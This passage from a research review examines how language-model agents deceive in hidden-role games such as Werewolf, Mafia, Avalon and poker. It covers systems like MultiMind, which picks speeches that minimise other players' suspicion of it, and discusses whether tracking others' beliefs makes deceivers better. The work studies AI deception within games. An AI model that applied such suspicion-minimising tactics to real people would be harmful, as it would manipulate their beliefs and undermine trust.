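In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) seated seven different models at one table, so the players had more real differences to learn. They also tested memory by starting sessions with or without notes from an earlier tournament. Over ten pairs of sessions, GPT-5.4 averaged about 115 more chips per session with the notes than without them, while Kimi K2 averaged about 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 about 43 fewer. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the researchers didn't measure bluffing in this test.

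In their main tournament of 1,000 hands, Grok 4 scored highest both for bluffing and for reading opponents, but this is weak evidence that the two go together. Its bluffing score is based on only six bluffs, four of which worked, and the researchers ask for at least 20 before trusting the score. The judge that decided whether a bluff was intentional checked only whether the model knew its own hand was weak. Grok also came second in chips, far behind Claude Opus 4.6.

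*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a version of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status between pieces and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each turn, the model chose a move and estimated which piece was royal. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece it had rated more likely than not to be royal, it was right 1 time out of 62. Joshi notes that a model with this weakness can still win the game, though its opponent here was a simple program with fixed rules.

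### A typical observer and a particular one

An idealised observer does not represent any particular opponent, and how much this hurts a deceiver depends on the game and on how far the real opponent departs from the ideal.

Anna's balanced strategy earns at least 75 chips a hand however Ben plays. If he folds to every bet, she could earn 100 by bluffing with every weak hand, and if he always calls, she could earn 100 by never bluffing. Either way, ignoring his habits costs her 25 chips a hand. Trying to exploit them is riskier. If she assumes he always folds but he always calls, she earns only 50, so she has to be right more than half the time to gain anything. If she were right 55% of the time, like the labels in Lin and Hou's study, she would gain less than 3 chips a hand. This is a good reason for Pluribus to ignore its opponents' habits when they are strong professionals who give it little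 to exploit. Against a beginner who rarely folds, it gives up more by doing so.

Red has no such protection, because the same action can reassure one observer and alarm another. Suppose a blue player has often met hostile soldiers who hold their fire to win trust. He now thinks 60% of hostile soldiers and 20% of friendly ones hold their fire, which reverses the earlier figures. Of the 80 soldiers, 18 hostile and 10 friendly ones would hold their fire, so his suspicion that a soldier who does so is hostile rises from 3 in 8 to 9 in 14. An agent that still assumed the earlier figures would calculate that suspicion had fallen to 1 in 6, credit itself with the full bonus, and walk towards a player who was about to shoot it.

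The agents would correct this mistake during training, because they learn alongside their observers and keep adjusting their estimates. The agents in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* faced only opponents from the same eight runs, so it is unknown how they would do against unfamiliar ones. In Werewolf or Mafia, a player may have only one game to learn who is trusting and who is wary, and several people with different suspicions vote. A deceiver therefore needs a separate estimate for each voter, which researchers have tried to supply by adding belief models to language models.

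## Werewolf agents given a belief model

The simplest way to get a language model to think about its listeners is to prompt it to. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this in six-player Avalon with a method called recursive contemplation. Before speaking, the agent guesses every player's role, thinks in private and drafts a speech. It then considers how each of the other roles, good and evil, would interpret the draft, and rewrites it. The guesses about roles are first-order beliefs, which the agent carries from one turn to the next. Its predictions of how listeners will react are second-order beliefs, but it works these out afresh for every speech.

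Good players won 15.0% of games against evil players when both sides only reasoned step by step, and 83.3% when the good players used recursive contemplation. Some of this gain came from running the rewriting on GPT-4 while the baseline ran on GPT-3.5, but a baseline that ran entirely on GPT-4 still won only 40.0%.

The method also helped the deceivers. Evil players without it won at most about 17% of games against good players who had it, but when both sides had it, evil won 70.6%. Wang and colleagues report that the good side won 19.4% of those games, which leaves a tenth unaccounted for. It is less clear that the deceivers gained from thinking about listeners. Removing the steps about roles and listeners mattered most to the good side, while the evil side depended more on having a second draft. A deceiver may gain simply from rereading a speech before making it, especially if a better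 model does the rereading.

### What a listener's belief is worth

Researchers have worked out exactly how much a listener's belief is worth to a speaker in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a small variant of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles move cards during the night. The Robber, for example, may swap cards with another player. The card a player holds at the end decides which side that player is on.

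Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, analysed a game between two werewolves and a Robber, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the Robber has taken a werewolf's card, he is now a werewolf, and the player he robbed has joined the village without knowing it. The two original werewolves have to judge from what he says whether he swapped. Jin and colleagues found equilibria in which the Robber's average payoff depends only on α, the probability they give to his not having swapped. Their result simplifies to

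payoff = 1 + x − x², where x = 1 / (2α)

and α lies between 1/4 and 1/2. A Robber who leaves them thinking there is a one in three chance that he didn't swap averages 0.25. One who brings them to exactly one half always wins, whatever he really did in the night.

The Robber therefore benefits from talking only by influencing what the others believe. He doesn't necessarily have to estimate α, because a Robber who had learned by trial and error which story wins could say the same things.

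Jin and colleagues also built language-model agents for a five-player version. One, called Belief, writes down its guesses about everyone's role before it speaks. Against opponents running on Google's Gemini, it won 40% of games, the same as ReAct, a plain agent that reasons and then acts, but it drew more votes (1.73 a game compared with 1.23). Another agent adds a trained policy that picks a tactic, such as honest evidence or deceptive accusation. It won 70% of games and drew 1.10 votes a game. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so small differences mean little, and the figures combine all the roles. Still, the results show no sign that guessing roles reduced suspicion of the agent.

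### MultiMind's table of suspicions

A deceiver benefits from knowing who suspects it. In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an agent for the same five-player game. The agent estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player, including the agent itself.

A language model first reduces each speech to statements with three parts: the speaker, one of seven acts, and the player the act concerns. The acts are supporting someone, suspecting someone, and saying that someone holds one of the five roles. Players can also make these statements about themselves, for example by claiming to be the seer. When humans play, other models also assign one of eight emotions to the speaker's face and one to their tone of voice. A small network takes the whole sequence as input and outputs a table B, where B[j, i] is the probability that player j thinks player i is a werewolf. Each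 row adds up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 games between language models. After every speech, they asked each player whom that player suspected, and the network learned to predict the answers. For play against people, they trained it further on 184 recorded human games. Where the recordings had no notes on what a player was thinking, they used GPT-4o's guess about whom the player suspected as training data.

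To decide what to say, MultiMind looks for the plan that makes the total suspicion against it as small as possible:

total = Σ B[j, i], summed over every player j other than the agent i

A plan consists of a facial expression, a tone and up to three statements. There are about 2.7 million plans with three statements, so MultiMind samples 500 with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds plans step by step and chooses the branch with the highest value of

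average reward + 1.414 · √(ln N / n)

where the reward is the total suspicion with a minus sign, n is the number of times the search has tried the branch, and N is the number of times it has tried the step before. The second term gives neglected branches another chance. A language model then turns the best plan into a speech.

Suppose that MultiMind is choosing between two plans, with these invented estimates of how strongly each player would suspect it.

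| Player | Now | After accusing Frank | After claiming to be the seer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Kim | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Lee | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Omar | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

MultiMind would accuse Frank, even though it would probably lose Frank's vote by doing so and might lose no votes with the other plan. The suspicion total doesn't reflect how suspicion is spread among the players, and the search uses only the suspicion right after the agent's own speech, before anyone replies. The network's input is also limited to what players say and show in public. If the real seer has looked at the agent's card, MultiMind can't account for this until the seer hints at it.

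Even so, this is belief tracking, and it covers more than CICERO's estimate of what a player expected it to do that turn.

The total includes no term for the agent's own role or for whether a statement is true, so werewolves and villagers can use the same search. When the search works, it gives the other players a false belief if the agent is a werewolf and a more accurate one if the agent is a villager.

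### Results as a werewolf and as a villager

Zhang and colleagues ran 400 five-player games, each with one werewolf. They drew each player at random from MultiMind, ReAct, Belief, the agent with trained tactics, and an agent that let the language model choose its own tactic.

| Agent | Werewolf: games | Werewolf: wins | Werewolf: votes received | Village: wins | Village: votes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
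| ReAct | 79 | 58.2% | 1.29 | 33.0% | 1.06 |
| Belief | 66 | 59.1% | 1.44 | 35.6% | 0.97 |
| Own choice of tactic | 82 | 67.1% | 1.20 | 35.9% | 0.98 |
| Trained tactics | 87 | 57.5% | 1.32 | 37.2% | 0.83 |
| MultiMind | 86 | 70.9% | 1.05 | 44.4% | 0.83 |

MultiMind came first as both werewolf and villager, but the evidence is weaker for the werewolf role. It won 61 of its 86 games as a werewolf, while the agent that chose its own tactic won 55 of 82. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 18 percentage points. Even MultiMind's lead over ReAct as a werewolf could be due to chance. As a villager, MultiMind clearly beat ReAct, by 11 points, but villagers in the same game win or lose together, so the result is less certain than it would be if MultiMind's 338 appearances were independent.

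The table also simplifies the roles. Zhang and colleagues used a "hard" setting in which, according to Jin and colleagues, the Robber swaps cards with a werewolf during the night. If the final cards decide the sides, one member of the village team started as a werewolf and may still be lying to help the werewolves.

In another experiment, every player on a team used the same agent, and MultiMind improved the village's results more than the werewolf's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that villagers who reason alike coordinate better. It may also help that each player has a fixed amount of suspicion to distribute. If four villagers all push it away from themselves, only the werewolf is left to receive it.

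### Did the suspicion estimates do the work?

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of MultiMind against ReAct, with 50 games as each side. They varied how many plans the search tried, how it searched and what produced the suspicion estimates.

| Source of suspicion estimates | Search | Plans tried | Wins as werewolf | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Tree search | 1,000 | 84% | 50% |
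| Trained network | Tree search | 500 | 84% | 48% |
| Trained network | Tree search | 200 | 76% | 26% |
| Gemini | Tree search | 200 | 78% | 28% |
| Trained network | Breadth-first | 500 | 80% | 42% |
| Trained network | Random | 500 | 76% | 38% |
| Trained network | Depth-first | 500 | 68% | 20% |

Increasing the search from 200 plans to 500 won the village side 11 more games out of 50 and the werewolf 4 more. With the same number of plans, Gemini's estimates worked about as well as the trained network's, but planning a speech took 634 seconds with Gemini and 4.4 seconds with the network. The network's main advantage is therefore speed, which leaves time to search more plans.

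All seven versions have a belief model, so comparing them can't show how much MultiMind depends on it. Even random search scores its plans with the suspicion estimates and keeps the best. A better control would run the same search on suspicion estimates from a different game. If the werewolf still won 84% of the time, the estimates would not be what helped it. The researchers report only votes and wins. They could also have questioned the players after MultiMind's speeches, as they did to collect training data, and checked whether suspicion fell as the network predicted.

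Zhang and colleagues tested MultiMind against eight volunteers, who played ten games each, with four agents in every game. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, the agent with trained tactics 40.6%, the humans 40.0% and ReAct 26.2%. Each human had one vote, so an agent would attract 0.25 human votes per game if people voted for the agents at random. MultiMind attracted 0.19, the agent with trained tactics 0.22 and ReAct 0.32. Each agent appeared about 64 times, so MultiMind had only about one more win and two fewer human votes than the agent with trained tactics. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these results by role, so it's unclear whether MultiMind was better at deceiving people or only at being believed when it was innocent.

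### An audit of 1,080 games

MultiMind's planner always acts on its belief estimates. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead showed estimates to agents that could ignore them, then recorded what the agents did. The agents, all running on the same DeepSeek model, played nine-player Werewolf with three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch who can save or poison a player, and a hunter who can shoot someone.

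An accurate belief shows that an agent inferred the roles only if it couldn't look them up, so only the game engine stores the true roles. Before each decision, a program compiles a text record of what that player is entitled to know, such as a seer's own checks, and passes only this to the language model. The component that updates beliefs during play doesn't read the true roles either.

For each player, this system keeps the probability that every other player holds each role. When something happens, such as an accusation or a vote, it changes each probability b by

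logit(new b) = logit(old b) + w · d · c

where logit(b) = ln(b / (1 − b)), the logarithm of the odds. The weight w depends on the kind of event, d gives the direction in which the event points for that role, and c is how credible the observer finds the source. Working with log-odds lets evidence add up while keeping every probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that Kim is a werewolf, which is a logit of −0.85. Lee accuses Kim, and w and d are both 1. If the player trusts Lee (c = 0.8), the logit rises to −0.05 and the probability to about 49%. If the player doesn't trust Lee (c = 0.2), the probability rises only to about 34%. Gao and colleagues set the factors by hand and call the method a heuristic inspired by Bayes' rule, not an exact application of it.

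The audit tracks beliefs about players' roles. A werewolf may see each player's probable role, but the summaries that Gao and colleagues describe don't estimate how strongly the villagers suspect that werewolf. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not a full model of theory of mind. In this report's terms, it provides only first-order beliefs, so it can't be used to test whether deceivers benefit from second-order ones.

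The 1,080 games fall into eight groups. In the table, "village" means everyone who isn't a werewolf. The gap is the average werewolf probability the system gave to real werewolves minus the average it gave to everyone else. Agreement is how often an agent targeted the player its beliefs ranked first.

| Who saw beliefs | Games | Village win rate | Top suspect was a werewolf | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
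| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – | – | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 0.686 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Village only | 150 | 0.253 | 0.493 | 0.043 | 0.370 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.092 |
| Everyone, simpler update rule | 120 | 0.333 | 0.668 | 0.347 | 0.201 |
| Everyone, instructed to follow beliefs only when they are sharp | 80 | 0.412 | 0.653 | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| Everyone, with a stronger instruction to follow beliefs | 80 | 0.362 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.280 |
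| Everyone, with many games running at once | 100 | 0.300 | 0.706 | 0.359 | 0.284 |

The main comparison is between the first two groups, which used the same 200 random seeds. Showing beliefs to every player raised the village's win rate from 0.205 to 0.390. With beliefs, the village won 58 games that it had lost without them and lost 21 that it had won (p < 0.001).

### Having a belief and acting on it

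The agents that saw beliefs acted on their top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the village and the werewolves. A werewolf's top suspect is usually a teammate, so a werewolf that ignores the ranking is playing sensibly. In the games where only one side saw beliefs, village agents acted on their top suspect 37% of the time and werewolves 9%.

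Even 37% doesn't show that the beliefs guided the agents. An agent and the belief system see the same accusations and votes, so they might often pick the same target independently. Gao and colleagues could have measured how often this happens, because their system can calculate beliefs in the background for agents that never see them. They report no agreement figure for games in which agents didn't see the beliefs.

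Beliefs can also influence an agent that doesn't pick the top suspect, for instance by making it more cautious, as may have happened with the witch. Witches who saw no beliefs used poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned someone on their own side in 22 of them. Those who saw beliefs used it in 11 games and made this mistake in 4. Both groups poisoned 7 werewolves, so they differed only in how often they poisoned their own side. The improvement in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but based on few cases. Even if every mistake had lost the village a game, 18 fewer mistakes would explain only about half of its 37 additional wins.

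Gao and colleagues also tried telling agents more forcefully to follow their beliefs. Agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village won slightly less often, though that difference was well within the margin of error. They suggest the beliefs were often too flat to be worth following. When only the village saw beliefs, the system rated real werewolves just 4 percentage points more suspicious than everyone else. Its top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random guess among the eight other players at the start of the game.

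### Why beliefs shown to werewolves helped the village

Oddly, the village did better when only the werewolves saw beliefs (0.313) than when only the village saw them (0.253). Gao and colleagues conclude that the beliefs didn't work simply by helping the players who saw them infer roles.

The order of the two may be due to chance. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 16 if the games are independent. When the researchers repeated the condition in which everyone saw beliefs, with more games running at once, the village's win rate fell by 9 points, although no model calls failed. The village's gain when only the werewolves saw beliefs does need explaining. Its win rate was 11 points higher than when nobody saw them, with an interval from about 1 to 20. This is fairly good evidence of an effect, but Gao and colleagues made several comparisons and didn't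 correct for that.

Prompt wording is one possible cause. The agents that saw no beliefs still had a prompt designed around beliefs, with the content removed, and this may have handicapped them. That could have inflated the villagers' gain when everyone saw beliefs. It can't explain their gain when only the werewolves saw them, because only the werewolves' prompts had changed, so the werewolves must have played worse. Perhaps a section about likely werewolves made the model think and talk like a villager hunting for them, regardless of which names it listed.

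The village's beliefs barely separated werewolves from everyone else, so it makes sense that seeing those beliefs helped the village little. This doesn't explain why the werewolves did worse than before, because their beliefs were accurate, and even useless beliefs should have left their results unchanged.

The remaining possibility is that accurate beliefs hurt the werewolves, who already know their teammates and so didn't need them. Seeing a teammate at the top of a list of suspects might make a werewolf defend that teammate less, or speak of them as a suspect. Gao and colleagues agree that such beliefs are less useful to werewolves and suggest estimating who is probably the seer, witch or hunter instead. But they don't analyse the werewolves' speeches or votes, so there is no direct evidence that the werewolves betrayed each other. Open confessions are an unlikely cause, since a filter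 screened every action for leaked roles and no leaks got past it in the 200 games where everyone saw beliefs.

I think the cause is in the werewolves' prompts, but these games can't show whether it was the wording or the names. Gao and colleagues propose a control that could separate the two, in which agents see the usual belief section with its contents shuffled. If shuffled beliefs hurt the werewolves as much as accurate ones, the cause is the wording, and if only accurate beliefs hurt them, it is the names. Neither outcome would show what a werewolf could do with an estimate of how strongly each villager suspects it, which none of the eight groups received.

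## Asking players what they believe during the game

Gao and colleagues gave their werewolves no estimate of who suspected them. MafiaScope, a testbed that Karpov and colleagues built for Mafia, prompts players during the game to estimate who suspects them.

### Questions put to a copy

The games have seven players, two of them Mafia. After every public message, each living player answers several private questions in a copy of its conversation, and the game continues from the original.

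Researchers can ask an agent what role each other player has and how confident it is, from 0 to 100. They can also ask it to rank the living players from most to least suspicious, or to say who trusts or suspects it, which is a question about second-order beliefs. Researchers can include the agent's earlier answers in later questions, though Karpov and colleagues warn that this may anchor the agent to those answers.

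The game engine records every player's role but not who suspects whom, so it can score only the role guesses directly. Karpov and colleagues score a second-order prediction by comparing it with what the other player reported at the same moment, so the score measures whether two self-reports agree. If Kim predicts that Lee suspects her, they check what role Lee has just given Kim. Lee counts as suspecting her if he called her Mafia with a confidence of at least 50, as trusting her if he gave her any other role with at least that confidence, and as neutral otherwise.

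### How often confident guesses were right

The main results come from 30 games that DeepSeek's model played in Russian. In round 1, non-Mafia players answered "Unknown" to 91.6% of the 2,526 questions about roles, and they identified a Mafia player in 13 of 842 chances (1.5%). In round 2, they identified one in 125 of 200 (62.5%). Some of this improvement comes from the rules, because each elimination leaves fewer candidates.

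An agent is well calibrated if about 90% of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right. These players were not well calibrated. The table shows the results for role guesses with a stated confidence of 80 to 100, in the main batch and two others.

| Batch | Games in batch | Confident guesses | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Russian | 30 | 722 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
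| DeepSeek, mixed | 10 | 743 | 85.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 8,714 | 86.5% | 49.0% |

Stated confidence carried some information above 80 but almost none below it. In an earlier version of Karpov and colleagues' analysis, which covered 32 DeepSeek games, guesses were right 46.4% of the time at a confidence of 20 to 39, 43.0% at 40 to 59, and 46.0% at 60 to 79. Randomly assigning the living players' roles would have been right 41% to 45% of the time.

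Language models aren't always this overconfident. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), an experiment that adds a role to Werewolf, DeepSeek was right at least 99% of the time when it flagged deception with at least 95% confidence. Guessing a role is a different task from flagging deception, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that calibration in one game doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

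Karpov and colleagues left the Mafia out of this analysis because Mafia players already know who the Mafia are, so the figures describe only the players being deceived. It would be useful to check how confident the deceivers are about who suspects them, but Karpov and colleagues score those answers only as labels.

### Predicting who suspects you

In their second-order predictions, agents greatly overestimated how often other players suspected them. In the main batch, Karpov and colleagues compared 5,301 of these predictions with the other player's report. Agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, while the other players reported it 420 times, a ratio of 2.63 (95% confidence interval 2.15 to 3.25). At least 62% of the predictions of suspicion were therefore wrong, because at most 420 of them could have been right.

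These predictions include those of the Mafia players, who are the deceivers. Karpov and colleagues left out only the pairs in which both players were Mafia, and they don't break down the 2.63 figure by role. The earlier version gives figures by role for other games. In the 32 DeepSeek games, players outside the Mafia predicted suspicion 1.84 times as often as others reported it, while Mafia players predicted it 1.08 times as often. In 100 games with GPT-4o-mini, the figure for Mafia players was 1.36.

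I doubt the split shows that the deceivers are better at judging whether others suspect them, because the scoring favours them. At the start of a game, a villager faces six other players, two of whom are Mafia and know that the villager is innocent. If they answer the private question honestly, they count as trusting the villager even while they accuse it in public. Suppose a villager judges correctly how often the other four villagers suspect it, but can't tell who the Mafia are and so assumes the same rate for all six players. It will predict suspicion 1.5 times as often as players report it. A Mafia player doesn't have this problem, because all five players it is scored on could sincerely suspect it.

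Over all 40 scored pairs at a full table, the same assumption gives a ratio of 1.33. The main batch's ratio was much higher, at 2.63, so its agents probably did expect too much suspicion. The ratios in the other two batches, 1.53 and 1.62, were closer to 1.33.

The ratio also depends on how confident a Mafia guess must be to count as suspicion. In the 32 games, it was 1.32 with a threshold of 30, 1.53 at 50, and 3.05 at 70. A role label can also miss a suspicion. In one game that Karpov and colleagues describe, a player called Bailey moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects and later voted to eliminate Gray, but it kept reporting Gray as a villager with a confidence of 75. Under the rule, this counted as trust, so if Gray had predicted Bailey's suspicion, the prediction would have been scored as wrong.

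A ratio near 1 also doesn't show whether a player has correctly identified who suspects it. A Mafia player who thinks only Kim suspects it, when only Lee does, has a ratio of exactly 1. The earlier version has a better measure of this, the share of predictions that matched the other player's report as suspicion, trust or neutrality. In the 32 games, 54.7% matched, compared with 44.7% for always giving the most common answer. In the 30-game batch and the GPT-4o-mini games, the agents did 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points worse than that baseline. The matching figures aren't split by role, so they don't show how well the deceivers did.

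### Whether asking changes the game or the answer

To test whether the questions affected play, Karpov and colleagues ran 240 games and asked questions in a randomly chosen half. The Mafia won 84 of the 120 games with questions and 89 of the 120 without (p = 0.565). Games in both groups were about equally long, with a median of three rounds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rates (with questions minus without) runs from about −15 to 7 percentage points, so the test by itself couldn't exclude a moderate effect. But the questions go to copies of the players' conversations, so there is no obvious way for them to influence play, and a search of 113,794 messages in the real conversations found no trace of them.

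Stability is the weaker point. The 46.7% disagreement mentioned earlier is between repeated answers about the player's top suspect, and it varies greatly by phase of the game. At four moments during introductions, 30 of 40 pairs of answers disagreed, and at two moments during the night, 12 of 20 did. At two moments during voting and one during discussion, none of the 30 pairs disagreed. It makes sense that an agent with no evidence would name a different suspect each time. The later agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only three moments.

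A larger test in the earlier version used 40 saved moments, again with five answers each, and weighted them to resemble the games as a whole. The top suspect differed between repeats 34.8% of the time overall and 21% of the time in round 1. During play, it changed from one step to the next 48.7% of the time. Much of what looks like an agent changing its mind may therefore be chance variation in its answers.

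Neither check shows whether an agent uses the belief it reports.

### Knowing and doing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. We take for granted that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction. They argue that we can't assume this about a language model, which may choose a move that doesn't fit its own answer to a question about the opponent.

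Their demonstration uses rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. They asked each model to choose its next move and, in a separate prompt, to predict the opponent's. They measured play by regret, the average points per round by which the model fell short of the best possible play. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who picks at random has a regret of 1. The last column gives the regret the model would have had if it had played the move that beats the one it predicted.

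| Player | Correct predictions | Regret as played | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 93.7% | 0.891 | 0.095 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted the coming actions and still played hardly better than chance. These are old models, and they were predicting actions rather than beliefs, so the results are weak evidence about a current model playing Mafia. But a MafiaScope question is also a separate prompt, so an agent may answer it correctly without using the answer in play. The reverse is also possible. Riemer and colleagues point out that an agent can adapt well without any explicit model of the other player, so a deceiver that answers badly about who suspects it might still handle suspicion skilfully. *Agentic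 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the problem the "knowing-doing gap".

In Mafia the gap looks smaller, at least for votes. In the main batch, players outside the Mafia voted for the top suspect they had just reported in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), compared with 23.5% expected from random choice. However, the report and the vote may both just follow the public conversation. The earlier version tested this by predicting votes from that conversation alone, for instance by assuming that everyone votes for the most accused player. In the 30-game batch, the best such rule predicted 78.1% of votes correctly and the private reports predicted 85.6%. In the 32 games, the private reports had no reliable advantage over the rule. So private reports sometimes improve slightly on predictions from the public conversation.

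Deceivers' reports are harder to trust. In the DeepSeek games, Mafia players voted for someone they had privately labelled Mafia in only 8 of 27 votes, about the rate expected by chance. This would fit with players labelling their partners truthfully and protecting them. With GPT-4o-mini, Mafia players voted for someone they had labelled Mafia in 69.2% of 227 cases. Either they often voted against their own partners, or they answered the private question in character, as villagers hunting for the Mafia. Karpov and colleagues note that Mafia players' reports may be strategic. If these players stayed in character in private, their answers about who suspects them may also be part of the deception.

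### A hidden fact that moves

A role in Mafia stays the same all game, so a player who has worked it out can stop thinking about it. In the chess variant that Joshi used, the hidden fact is which piece is royal (the Regent), and this can change during the game. A player may secretly transfer royal status from the fourth turn, and may do so again after 15 more moves. The software announces check whenever the original king is under attack, even if it is no longer royal, so a player may rescue that king to hide the transfer. This is closer to Diplomacy than to Mafia because the player is hiding its own decision.

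The language model gave its estimate in the same response as its move, listing the squares where the opponent's Regent might be and a probability for each. Joshi scored these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth, which is 1 if the Regent was there and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 70% to a piece that isn't the Regent scores 0.49, while spreading the probability evenly over 14 pieces would score about 0.005 for that piece.

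Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 confident captures across two separate batches of games. It was right in none of the 22 in the first batch and one of the 40 in the second. In both batches, its Brier score at captures was about seven times as high as that of an even spread, and confident captures accounted for about 99% of the gap between the two scores. Selection explains some of this, since pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the one a player is protecting. But the model's estimates were also worse than an even spread over all turns after the first few, including those without a capture.

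Four other set-ups did better, though on few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, Gemini 3 Flash with a longer output limit in 4 of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Joshi cautions that only the first and last of the five set-ups differ reliably.

The moves also had little to do with the stated beliefs. Among captures where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named at least two candidate squares, it took a piece on one of them in 24 of 91 cases (26.4%). Shuffling the captures among comparable positions gave about the same rate, 29.2%. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then captured on the third for ordinary tactical reasons. The Regent was there and the model won, so the result alone would wrongly suggest that it had worked out where the Regent was.

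The opposing program moved its Regent at close to random times. Even a tracker that Joshi built with access to the game's internal records did not reliably beat assigning equal probability to every option. The model can't fairly be blamed for not finding the Regent, but it could have stated a low confidence. The experiment tested only first-order beliefs. The model was also hiding its own Regent, but Joshi didn't ask where it thought the opponent believed that Regent was.

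### The comparison that is missing

If deception works by tracking beliefs, a Mafia player should do better in games where it knows more accurately who suspects it. A search found no study that relates this accuracy to results game by game, though one may exist.

Some studies measure deception or belief, but not both. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) measures how well language models deceive in Mafia by how often a separate model can pick out the Mafia from the transcript. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how observers' beliefs change after an accusation. *Triadic Werewolf* comes closest to comparing the two, but its results are the opposite of what one would expect if tracking beliefs helped models win. The Doctor protects a player each night and so has to guess whom the werewolves will attack. Doctors played by Llama guessed correctly 62% to 100% of the time,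 depending on the round. Doctors played by GPT-4.1, the model that won the most games, guessed correctly 65% of the time on the first day, 14% on the second and 33% on the third. *Triadic Werewolf* suggests that GPT-4.1 overthinks what the werewolves might be planning. But the Doctor is an honest role, its guess predicts an action rather than a belief, and three models are too few to establish any relation between guessing and winning.

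MafiaScope already asks nearly all the questions a proper analysis would need. Just before a Mafia player speaks, the researcher would ask it for the probability that each villager suspects it, and ask each villager whether they suspect it. The Brier score would then measure how well the player knows who suspects it, which the ratio doesn't measure. Suppose Kim suspects the Mafia player and Lee doesn't. One Mafia player gives 80% for Kim and 10% for Lee, and its average score is 0.025. Another gives 45% for each and scores about 0.25. Both expect the same total amount of suspicion, so the ratio would be the same for both.

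The researcher would next have to subtract the accuracy that anyone could get from the public conversation, since a Mafia player whom everyone trusts scores well just by predicting trust. One way is to have a copy of the same model make the same predictions from the public conversation alone, and count only how much more accurate the Mafia player is. The researcher should then measure an outcome that comes after the prediction, such as the change in the villagers' suspicion after the Mafia player's next message, or whether they vote it out that day. Comparing messages by the same model would rule out the possibility that better predictors deceive better only because they are stronger models.

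Wins are a poor outcome for testing whether better second-order beliefs help the Mafia, partly because the test needs so many games. Suppose the Mafia win 80% of games in which their second-order beliefs are better than usual, and 70% of the rest. A researcher would need about 580 games for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 30-game batch, of which the Mafia won 17, is much too small. The 32 games are useless for this purpose because the Mafia won 31 of them. Unstable answers also make an effect harder to detect, because noise in a measurement weakens any correlation with it. If half the variation in measured accuracy were noise, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.21. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would reduce the noise.

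A correlation would leave the cause open, but MafiaScope can replay a game from a saved moment with a changed message. Karpov and colleagues tried this with votes. At one decision by a player called Dana, they continued the game from 20 versions of what Dana might have said, and the villagers won in three. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't separate the effect of the words from luck. The same tool could test a deceiver's beliefs. From one saved moment, a Mafia player would get the villagers' actual reports about it in some branches and reports from another game in the others, with many continuations of each. If villagers trusted the player more in the branches with the real reports, the content of those reports would have to be the cause.

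## What language-model deceivers say and whether listeners catch it

A Mafia player might gain little from accurate reports of who suspects it if the villagers believe whatever they hear, because any plausible story would then work. Sperber and colleagues' argument that deceivers need to understand their targets assumes that the targets check what they are told, so whether it applies to these games depends on how carefully language models check what other players say.

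### Whose word counts as a lie

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, had language models play 100 games of eight-player Werewolf and judge one another's statements. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. Every other player privately made the same judgement and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each player's running suspicion of a speaker then changed by the rule

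new suspicion = 0.7 · latest score + 0.3 · old suspicion

Suppose a villager's suspicion of Kim is 0.3, and Kim makes a remark that he scores at 0.9 for suspiciousness. His suspicion rises to 0.72. If her next remark sounds harmless and scores 0.1, his suspicion falls to 0.29, so a single harmless-sounding remark cancels the effect of a blatantly suspicious one.

Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns and that listeners judged 52% of statements correctly. The werewolves won 70 games, the village won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

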